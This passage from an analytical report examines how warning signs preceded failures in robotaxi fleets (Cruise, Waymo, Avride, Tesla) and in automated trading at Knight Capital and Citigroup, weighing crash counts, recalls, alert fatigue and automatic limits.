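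The crash reports need more careful reading, because a total that mixes potholes, remote driving and software errors is a poor guide to any of them. Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened during driverless taxi service at no more than about 5 mph, and the two with reported injuries happened during faster tests with a driver on board, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Tesla's other robotaxi reports include a Model Y that drove over a pothole in Dallas, after which a passenger reportedly sought medical care (The Machine Record, *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*), and a crash classed as a collision involving a remote operator (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*).

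### Avride's recall after minor crashes

The same process can move quickly, as it did with Avride, a smaller robotaxi developer. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 6 May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Only one crash caused an injury, which was minor. According to The Machine Record, a register of incidents with automated systems, the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles' paths, failed to slow for stopped or slow traffic, and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. Avride replied that its incident rate per mile had steadily declined.

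On 20 August, three and a half months later, Avride recalled all 223 affected vehicles for a software update, due to be finished by the end of the month. Tesla's recall came 28 months after the emergency-vehicle inquiry began. Avride's recall was much easier because it ran the fleet itself and had no customers to persuade. It also only had to correct a specific behaviour, while Tesla had to change how two million people used their cars.

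The absence of a serious crash before the recall was weak evidence that the fault was harmless. Even after 16 crashes without serious harm, as many as one in six such crashes could be serious, at 95% confidence, according to the zero-failure formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to road deaths.

A year without serious crashes after August would not prove that the recall had saved anyone. The update might have prevented a death, but the crashes might also have stayed minor without it. The 223 vehicles may not have been driven enough for a serious crash to be likely, with or without the update.

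Sometimes the expected harm does not appear. *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (Reuters, 2026) reports that NHTSA closed the inquiry in July 2026 because it had found little demonstrated hazard. Four years of experience with a large fleet is much better evidence that harm is absent than a few months with a small one. But the 2017 decision on Autopilot shows that closing an inquiry settles only the question the agency investigated.

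Avride's update can be judged by whether unsafe lane changes became rarer per mile afterward. The company claims its incident rate is falling, but checking whether unsafe lane changes became rarer requires the mileage and a breakdown by type of crash. Collisions with objects partly in the lane also need monitoring, because NHTSA listed them among its concerns in May and the recall's description of the fault mentions only other vehicles.

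## Complaints about Cruise and Waymo robotaxis

Crashes revealed Avride's faults. For two larger robotaxi fleets, the clearest early warnings came from people outside the company, and most didn't involve a crash. Firefighters and transport officials in San Francisco complained about Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, for more than a year before one of its cars dragged a woman along a street. In Austin, school bus cameras filmed Waymo's cars passing the buses while children were getting on and off.

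### San Francisco's complaints about Cruise

Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. Several organizations had evidence of problems before the crash of 2 October 2023.

| First available | Signal | Who held it | Lead time | What it pointed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Cars stalled in traffic, sometimes in front of buses | City transport officials | Over a year | Blocked streets |
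| 2022 | Cars obstructing fire crews | Fire department | Over a year | Blocked emergency vehicles |
| December 2022 | Inquiry into hard braking and stranded cars | NHTSA | 10 months | Rear-end crashes and blocked streets |
| August 2023 | Collision with a fire engine | California DMV | 6 weeks | Failure to give way to emergency vehicles |
| Before October 2023 | Internal assessments of the risk to children | Cruise | Unclear | Too little caution around pedestrians |

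By August 2023, the fire department had logged more than 50 incidents that year involving Cruise and Waymo cars. The cars had blocked fire engines and driven into emergency scenes. In one case, firefighters smashed a Cruise car's window to stop it from running over their hoses. The state's utilities commission nevertheless allowed both companies to charge for rides across the city at all hours. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV told the company to halve its fleet.

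The internal documents became public only after the crash, when The Intercept reported on them in November 2023. Cruise staff had written that the company's cars might not take extra care around children. In one test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit the dummy with its side mirror at 28 mph. Cruise replied that the risk of hitting a child was very low.

### The crash of 2 October

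At about 9:30 pm, a human driver hit a woman crossing at Fifth and Market streets and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The car had barely begun to brake when it hit her at about 19 mph. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph while trying to pull out of traffic. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. A side camera had the woman's legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't keep track of them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

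Of the signals in the table, only the internal assessments concerned pedestrians, and those were about children. The woman was an adult whom another car had thrown into the lane. None of the signals concerned what a car does after hitting someone, which is the part of this crash most clearly Cruise's fault.

Complaints about blocked streets may even have encouraged the wrong fix. A company that hears for a year that its cars are blocking streets has a good reason to make them pull over promptly, and the car dragged the woman while pulling over. Nothing public shows that the complaints shaped this part of the software, but anyone using them to decide what to fix would have worked on moving stranded cars out of the way rather than on keeping a car stopped.

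The complaints were still good evidence that Cruise's cars handled unusual situations badly. Such general evidence can justify running fewer cars, as the DMV ordered in August, because halving the fleet roughly halves the chance of every kind of crash, including kinds nobody has anticipated.

More testing might not have revealed the fault. When Cruise recalled the software in November 2023, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million driverless miles, so the expected number of such collisions was 0.05 to 0.5. Engineers could have looked for the fault with less effort by asking what the car would do if it misjudged where it had been hit.

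### What Cruise told regulators

The day after the crash, Cruise staff who already knew about the dragging met NHTSA, the DMV and other officials. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, the staff planned to let officials learn of the dragging from the video, but a poor internet connection prevented officials from seeing it clearly or in full. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV said it learned of it from another agency.

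Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but didn't find that staff had set out to deceive them. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA. Cruise later paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty. It also paid a $500,000 fine to resolve a criminal charge over a false report.

The omission mattered for safety as well as honesty. Although the first collision depended on another driver's actions, the car then pulled over because of software that hundreds of other Cruise cars were also running. Regulators needed to know about this behavior to decide whether to leave those cars on the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, after determining that the company's cars could not safely operate without a human driver (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

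### Why Waymo's cars passed school buses

Drivers in every American state must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading on an undivided two-lane road. The bus signals them to stop with flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for these signals, then drove on while the signals were still active.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the cars' failure to stay stopped for school buses to a bad interaction between two parts of the software. A long-standing feature kept the car from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, added a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school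 bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to clear the way.

Cruise's pull-over was a similar mistake. Both cars had correctly stopped, then moved because their software gave too much weight to keeping out of the way. Moving would have helped other drivers in ordinary traffic, and a test that rewards cars for not blocking others would give both companies a better score for it.

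The recall's explanation doesn't cover every violation. Waymo dates the first known event caused by the defect to 22 September, but Austin's cameras recorded a Waymo passing a bus in August, during the first week of classes, so that violation must have had another cause. Atlanta's schools count nine violations since May 2025, according to Blad, and some of those may also predate the release. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, while Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by the same date, though some of the difference could be due to paperwork.

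### How the pattern came to light

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Austin's first recorded violation of the school year |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo attributes to the defect |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| 5 November | Waymo starts the software update and writes to Austin's schools |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes the update |
| 20 November | Austin reports 19 violations, five since Waymo's letter |
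| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| Mid-January 2026 | Austin's count reaches 24 |
| 25 March | A further violation in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens an inquiry into the fix, covering 2,895 vehicles |

Austin's school district had footage of Waymos passing its school buses before it knew there was a pattern. All 519 of its buses carry cameras, and a contractor screens the footage for the district's police, who mail citations to the vehicles' owners. But an assistant police chief told FOX 7 Austin that the bus drivers hadn't reported anything about Waymo (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). The district reviewed its footage only after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus.

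The same video prompted the first federal inquiry. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists one incident and no injuries. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency reasoned that there had probably been other violations besides the one a bystander happened to film. The footage from Austin showed that there had been.

Waymo's own monitoring also picked up the event of 22 September. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and traced the cause. On 30 October the company decided to send out a correction without waiting for its next regular release. This response was fast compared with the Tesla recall. What followed is more informative because Waymo had taken the problem seriously and thought it knew the cause.

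### Nineteen violations and a promised fix

On 5 November Waymo told Austin's school district that software updates were in place to fix the problem. Two weeks later the district's lawyers replied with *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025). They counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a school bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

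The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", but the cars in all five violations may have been running the old software. The 19 recordings end on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo didn't finish updating its cars until 17 November. The violations do show that Waymo's reassurance was premature, since the district had no way to know that some cars on its streets might still lack the fix.

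The district also asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo declined, saying it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. In Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it would pause and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced the recall in early December but kept its cars running.

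### Violations after the update

Waymo cars illegally passed school buses four more times after Waymo said every car had the new software, three times in December and once on 12 January 2026. This brought the total to 24 violations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The twentieth violation may also have come after the update.

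Waymo said its performance had improved materially. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, about eight would have been expected in the five or six school weeks between the update and mid-January. There were four or five, but a count that low would occur by chance 10% to 20% of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed. The figures are consistent with the update having helped considerably or not at all.

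Waymo hasn't published how often its cars encountered stopped school buses. If it put more cars on Austin's streets that winter, violations per encounter could have fallen even with a steady total. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the number of encounters for each vehicle. A company that wants to prove its fix worked should publish this number.

In early December, the district lent Waymo its parking lot and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test, but two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo described the session as collecting data on different light patterns. Such data can help software recognise buses, but a short test is a poor way to measure a rare failure. If a car wrongly drives on once in every 500 encounters, 100 trials in a parking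 lot have only an 18% chance of showing the failure.

### The remote agent's answer

The violation on 12 January had at least partly a different cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. Waymo has remote assistance staff who advise the cars when the software is unsure, and the car sent them the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

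The software had correctly stopped the car and sent the right question to a person, who answered it wrongly. Changing how the software weighs blocking a bus against waiting for it would not have prevented that error. Requiring a second opinion before a car leaves a possible school bus, or making the car wait until the lights go off, might have helped. Waiting a minute needlessly annoys the drivers behind, but that matters less than the safety of children on the street.

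Remote staff can therefore correct the software when it is wrong, but every question they receive also gives them a chance to overrule it when it is right. Their net effect on safety depends on how often each happens. NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance and to provide video of any case that involved it, but neither agency has published how many of the violations involved a remote agent. A Senate investigation has since raised concerns about robotaxi companies' use of remote staff, according to School Bus Fleet.

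Five passenger vehicles also passed the bus that morning. The NTSB describes only Waymo's car as stopping before it passed.

If a car passed a school bus after the update, it could mean that the update hadn't reached the car, that the correction didn't work, or that the same behaviour had a second cause. Each of these needs a different remedy, and a count of violations doesn't show which one is needed. But in all three cases the problem isn't solved, which is what a school needs to know when deciding how to warn its bus drivers.

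### The second federal inquiry

The violations continued into spring. On 25 March, a Waymo passed a bus while children were boarding, and the NTSB added the incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into the update. It covers 2,895 vehicles, about three quarters of Waymo's own fleet (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*).

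NHTSA says most of the Waymo school bus incidents it counted came after the software fix. That is surprising, because the public record from Austin has 19 violations before the update was complete and only six or seven since. For NHTSA's statement to be true, its files must either leave out many of Austin's 19 or include later, unpublished incidents. The totals are confidential. The agency's summary lists eight citations from Austin and doesn't explain why that differs from the district's count, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

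Most of the incidents happened after the update, which makes it hard to argue that the update removed the problem. The cars didn't necessarily get worse, though. The defect was widespread for only about two months before Waymo's update, while the period since then includes most of a school year, so even a lower rate could easily have produced more incidents.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". That would be good evidence of improvement in Austin, where there were about 20 school weeks between late March and early November. By the rule of three, 20 weeks without a citation puts the likely upper limit at 0.15 violations a week, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. This assumes that the cameras and the police were working as before and that Waymo drove as much near the buses.

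The claim is much weaker for other cities. A citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it, and few other cities can be assumed to monitor violations as closely as Austin does. NHTSA can also count events in Waymo's records that never led to a citation. For example, the 22 September event in the recall report, which Waymo calls the first, didn't lead to one.

### A low crash rate and a persistent fault

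Waymo answers criticism of the school-bus violations by citing its overall safety record. It says its cars have 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.91 for human drivers, and 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Its safety chief repeated the pedestrian figure when announcing the recall, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

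A serious fault could exist despite these figures, because a problem in a tiny part of all driving hardly changes the overall average. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in October 2025. In a year it would have about 74 injury crashes at Waymo's rate and 407 at the human rate. If the school-bus fault injured one child a year, the total would rise to 75 and the rate from 0.71 to 0.72 per million miles, which is too small a change to notice on a chart.

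The crash rate shows whether a city is safer with these cars than with human drivers. Even if it is, that is no reason to ignore the violations, which show whether the cars do something specific that the company could stop.

Waymo also claims to be better than human drivers around school buses, and says its cars safely pass through thousands of school-bus encounters a week, though these may include buses that weren't loading. Human drivers set a low standard. Americans illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, according to Blad, and Austin's police have cited drivers of all kinds more than 7,000 times. Waymo's 24 are about 0.3% of those citations, but that figure means little without knowing Waymo's share of the traffic around the buses.

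Austin's assistant police chief pointed out that about 98% of the people cited for passing a stopped bus in the first semester didn't receive a second citation, while Waymo kept receiving them. He had a point, but the comparison favours people because Waymo is the registered owner of a whole fleet, whose cars meet far more buses than one driver does. Many drivers with only one citation may not have met another stopped bus in front of a camera. The better argument is that a fleet should improve faster than individual drivers, since one software update can correct every car.

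Whether Waymo was wrong to refuse the pause depends partly on how the risk of continuing compares with the risk of pausing. NHTSA says vehicles other than the buses struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023. If drivers made 42 million illegal passes in each of those years, that is at most one death for every 12 million passes. At that rate, 24 violations would carry a tiny risk. A pause would send some riders to human drivers. If it moved 100,000 miles a week from Waymo's cars to human-driven ones, the two crash rates imply about one extra injury crash every three weeks.

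This calculation is crude. It leaves out children who were injured but survived, and it relies on Waymo's own comparison with human drivers. An average illegal pass may also be much less dangerous than driving by while a student is still in the road. Even so, the calculation makes Waymo's refusal to pause more reasonable than it looked to the district. The weakness in Waymo's position was that it had options short of a full pause. Waymo could have kept its cars away from bus routes at the busiest times, or made them wait at every school bus until it understood the problem.

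In 2026, after trouble in construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find the causes, according to its later recall report. It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving nine days later. The restriction limited exposure to the fault while engineers were still looking for the causes, which is when a company knows least about how dangerous a fault is. It didn't end the trouble for good, since California's freeway ban followed in November.

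### Has the school-bus fault hurt a child?

There is no public record of an injury from this fault. Waymo's recall report lists no collisions linked to it, and the NTSB found that no crash occurred on 12 January. Bot Mutiny reviewed NHTSA's November filing and news reports about it, and found no mention of a child hurt in the school-bus incidents.

Twenty-four violations without an injury are too few to show that the risk is low. By the rule of three, the injury rate could still be as high as one in eight violations. The national figures suggest that the true risk is far lower, but they describe human drivers. Waymo's cars may be safer than human drivers when they pass a bus, because their sensors still scan for pedestrians, or more dangerous in situations that their software misinterprets.

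A Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, but no school bus appears to have been involved. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the child running into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during morning drop-off. She had minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and used its own model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

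That comparison starts from the moment the child became visible. A careful driver who saw double-parked cars, other children and a crossing guard might already have been going slower than 17 mph, and NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the setting. The collision is evidence about speed near schools, so adding it to the school-bus count would make the school-bus fault look more harmful than the record supports and make it harder to judge whether the update worked.

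The Waymo car behaved very differently from the Cruise car after the impact. It stopped in its lane almost immediately, and the girl got up and walked to the kerb, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. A remote agent called 911 and only later directed the car to pull over.

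## Unread and overridden alerts at Knight Capital and Citigroup

Austin's school district had footage of Waymo's violations for weeks before anyone looked for a pattern, and it still had time to act. Firms that use automated trading rarely have that long. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from a fault that lasted 45 minutes. Its staff had received 97 emails about the fault before the market opened. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London dismissed a list of 711 warnings with one click and began selling shares the bank did not intend to sell.

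### How Knight's router lost count

The main public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, a program called SMARS, received customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had filled each parent. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg that a parent order was complete, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked after the move.

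On 27 July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it had no counter. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass this on to the router. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012)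 reports a final loss of $461.1 million.

### Ninety-seven emails

At about 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, the router began processing a separate set of orders for early trading. The server that the technician had missed caused errors in these orders too. An internal system emailed a group of staff about the errors, about every 55 seconds on average. The emails named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled".

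Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The SEC says a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the loss.

Someone who glanced at the alert's wording, "Power Peg disabled," could have taken it as confirmation that a retired function was safely off. To find it odd, the reader had to know that the new code should have removed Power Peg altogether.

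In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, software engineer John Allspaw argues that the SEC's list of missed opportunities is a textbook case of hindsight bias. He asks whether the SEC's account would read differently if there had been one email, or 10,000, and whether staff had received such emails before and had reason to trust them. Engineers everywhere get alerts that they treat as normal noise.

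Testing this would require knowing how many similar messages Knight's staff received on ordinary mornings, which the SEC's order doesn't report. The order says staff generally ignored "these types of messages," which implies that they had received some before, but it doesn't say whether any of those mentioned Power Peg.

How strongly the emails signaled a disaster depends on the missing figure. Suppose the chance of a disastrous fault on any given morning is 1 in 10,000, and a similar batch of router emails arrives on one uneventful morning in five. The likelihood ratio is then at most 5, and the batch raises the chance of disaster to at most about 1 in 2,000. But if the words "Power Peg disabled" appear on only one uneventful morning in 1,000, the ratio could be as high as 1,000, and the chance could rise to about 1 in 11. The text of the emails may have been much more informative than their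 number, 97, which every account of the case mentions.

Even the weaker figure would have justified reading the alerts, because a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $460 million is an expected loss of $230,000, far more than an hour of an engineer's time costs. Knight was also launching new software on that router that morning. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced, cites industry experts who said a launch would normally put programmers on high alert.

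Allspaw is right that the emails alone don't prove negligence, but someone should probably have been reading them that morning. A firm can't have staff read every stream of messages it produces, though, because they would have no time for other work.

### After the market opened

The objection is much weaker for what happened after 9:30, because by then Knight's staff knew that something was wrong and no longer had to pick out a few odd messages from a normal day's traffic. They went through eight sets of software before finding the cause, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*. The SEC found that they never used the emails to diagnose the problem. A search of the inbox for the router's name would have turned up Power Peg.

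Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then started running Power Peg too, which sent out even more orders. Kitchen Soap points out that going back to the last working version is a standard response to a bad release, so the decision was reasonable given what they knew. The emails would have given them a reason to ask what the old code would do once the new code was gone.

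Comparing the files on the eight servers would have been a better warning than any email. All eight should have matched once the installation was finished, so any difference would have meant a mistake, and false alarms would have been rare. This review would have checked for the exact error Knight made, though Allspaw is right to doubt that reviews in general guarantee safety.

### The $2 million limit

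Knight had another signal that staff could read without understanding the software. Trades that its systems couldn't match to a customer's order went into a holding account, the 33 Account, with a $2 million limit. Senior staff saw a large position building there as the market opened.

Knight's staff saw the positions building up on a monitoring screen called PMON, which displayed positions but not limits, so whoever was watching had to remember the limit. PMON sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Neither the screen nor the limit could stop an order. The account holding the positions also held trades from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones came from.

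A limit connected to the router would have acted very quickly. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. If the positions had grown at a steady pace and the loss in proportion, an automatic stop would have had these effects:

| Automatic limit | Time to reach it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1 second | $0.1 million |
| $200 million | 81 seconds | $14 million |
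| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |
| None (what happened) | – | $460 million |

The times in the table are probably too short, because the real pace was uneven and trading on the exchange as a whole didn't peak until 9:58. But the table shows that even a loose limit can be useful. A stop at $2 million might have been a nuisance if the account often went over that amount on ordinary days. A limit of $200 million would hardly ever have interrupted normal business, and by this estimate it would still have prevented 97% of the loss.

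Knight was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell, and market makers have to stay in the market unless there is a major error, according to Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012). This obligation helps explain why Knight's managers hesitated to stop trading. It is a weaker argument against an automatic limit on the router alone, since the router carried only a fraction of Knight's trading.

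### Who could have switched it off

Some of Knight's employees sent managers alarmed messages within minutes of the market opening, Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report. Officials at the New York Stock Exchange called Knight at about 9:35 to ask about strange price swings, and had to call several times before deciding to shut the firm off, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). Nobody stopped the trading for more than half an hour.

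The emails sent before the opening never reached anyone who was expected to respond. The calls and messages after it did reach people with the authority to halt the router, but they tried to find the fault first. Searching for it with the router still running cost Knight about $10 million a minute. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and nobody had decided in advance that the router should be shut off first. With a stop rule, a firm makes that decision before an emergency. An automatic limit also shuts the system off without waiting for staff to act.

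### The market access rule

American regulators had already required such limits. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011, a year before Knight's loss. Under the rule, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls designed to block orders that would take the firm past a preset capital limit, are obviously wrong in price or size, or look like duplicates. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

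Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule. But it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight did have an automatic shutdown elsewhere, which stopped some of one trading group's strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

In October 2011, a Knight trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist. In both 2011 and 2012, Knight's systems sent mistaken prices or orders to the market and no later control stopped them, although the 2011 fault was unrelated to Power Peg and nobody could have predicted the 2012 failure from it. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only the exact problem at hand, fairly, because the 2011 loss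 was large enough to justify checking which other systems could fail in the same way.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty. In its announcement, the SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

Allspaw complains that terms such as "reasonably designed" are judged by the outcome, so controls count as adequate until the day of the accident. A reader replied under his post that the SEC had specified the necessary control years earlier, a capital limit at the point where orders leave for the market. The reader's argument is stronger. Hindsight can bias judgments about how high a limit should have been, but Knight had no firm-wide limit that could stop an order, even though the rule already required one.

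### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup did have limits that could stop orders, and its accident shows how such limits compare with warnings to people. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated and published their accounts on the same day, each titled *Final Notice* (2024).

The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth $7,684, so this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

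The trader checked the total in a field that normally shows the units multiplied by the index price. That morning the price feed was down and the system used a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. Traders can override soft blocks, which made up 646 of the warnings, but not the other 65, which were hard blocks. The most useful warning, about the total value of the basket, was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing price. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" instead of "Cancel all", without scrolling down.

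The layout only partly explains the error. The trader then clicked "OK" in a second box to confirm the remaining orders. That box plainly showed their value, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore all alerts after receiving many that need no action. This is partly sensible. A trader might see ten warning boxes a day, or 2,500 a year, and make a disastrous typing error once in ten years, so only one box in 25,000 matters. Spending a minute on each would take about 42 hours a year, and the trader would find nothing for years. Clicking through the boxes becomes a habit, so the trader is likely to click through the one that matters too.

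There is some evidence that this had happened on the same desk. In November 2020 a trader there closed a warning box that pointed to a real fault, causing a minor loss. The trader explained afterwards that traders often got the box because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, Citigroup's auditors had found that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate.

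Neither regulator reports how many warning boxes traders dismissed on ordinary days, so the strength of the warning is as uncertain as that of Knight's emails. Citigroup did not monitor the overrides, so it could not have known either. A daily count of the boxes, and of how many led a trader to change an order, would have shown whether the warnings had any effect.

The SEC's account suggests that Knight's emails went unread because nobody was assigned to read them, although the failure is often attributed to alert fatigue, as at Citigroup. Knight could have assigned someone to read the messages or filtered them automatically, whereas Citigroup needed fewer and better warnings. A single line with the basket's value would have been harder to miss than 711 lines about its parts.

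### What stopped the orders

The notices make it possible to trace where the $444 billion went:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| The trader cancelled them while they were still active | 42 | $24.6 billion |
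| The bank sold the shares | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The soft warnings stopped none of the basket, but automatic controls and rejections held back about 94% of it by value. Citigroup was also lucky that its trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the rest of the day. Even so, an index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million, according to the Bank of England.

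Within six seconds of the orders reaching Citigroup's trading system, 284 alerts about their size appeared on a monitoring screen. The team that normally watched the screen was on leave. Eight minutes before the mistake, it had handed over to another desk, which usually looked after outside clients' orders. As prices fell, that desk's staff phoned trading desks and read the newswires to find out why, while the alerts on their screen pointed to a single Citigroup trader.

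A separate risk team's filter removed 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 35 minutes after the mistake, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

By then the trader had already cancelled the orders. At 9:07 the trader had opened a risk screen to check a junior colleague's work, expecting a position of about plus $1.1 billion, and found minus $800 million and falling fast. The trader cancelled the orders at 9:10, after several attempts. The trader caught the error on the risk screen but not in the warning boxes, probably because the trader expected a specific number and the one on the screen was clearly wrong. It also helped that the trader could act without asking anybody.

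### Limits that fail quietly

An additional limit, a hard block on the total value of a basket, would have prevented the episode. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but London had none until 11 days after the accident. The mistaken basket was 111 times the New York limit and the intended one was about one-seventieth of it, so the block could have caught the error without interrupting the trader's normal work.

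Automatic limits can also stop working without anyone noticing. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock when its price moved by 5%. Staff raised the threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the accident. Traders on another desk changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times in 14 months without the approval they needed. Only 31 of these were increases, so the changes look more like carelessness than an attempt to get around the limit.

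The closest parallel to Knight came in May 2021, when a Citigroup router sent an exchange more than a million orders for one stock, at about 600 a second. A software bug had switched off Citigroup's check for duplicate orders four months earlier. The alerts came from that check, so the staff monitoring the system saw none, and the exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup did.

The PRA found that Citigroup tested its controls one system at a time and didn't follow a trade through all of them. A fuller test would send a dummy order through a copy of the whole system to see whether the limits block it as they should. Citigroup could have run that test every night, which would have revealed the missing duplicate check within a day.

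## An order-flow measure and the 2010 Flash Crash

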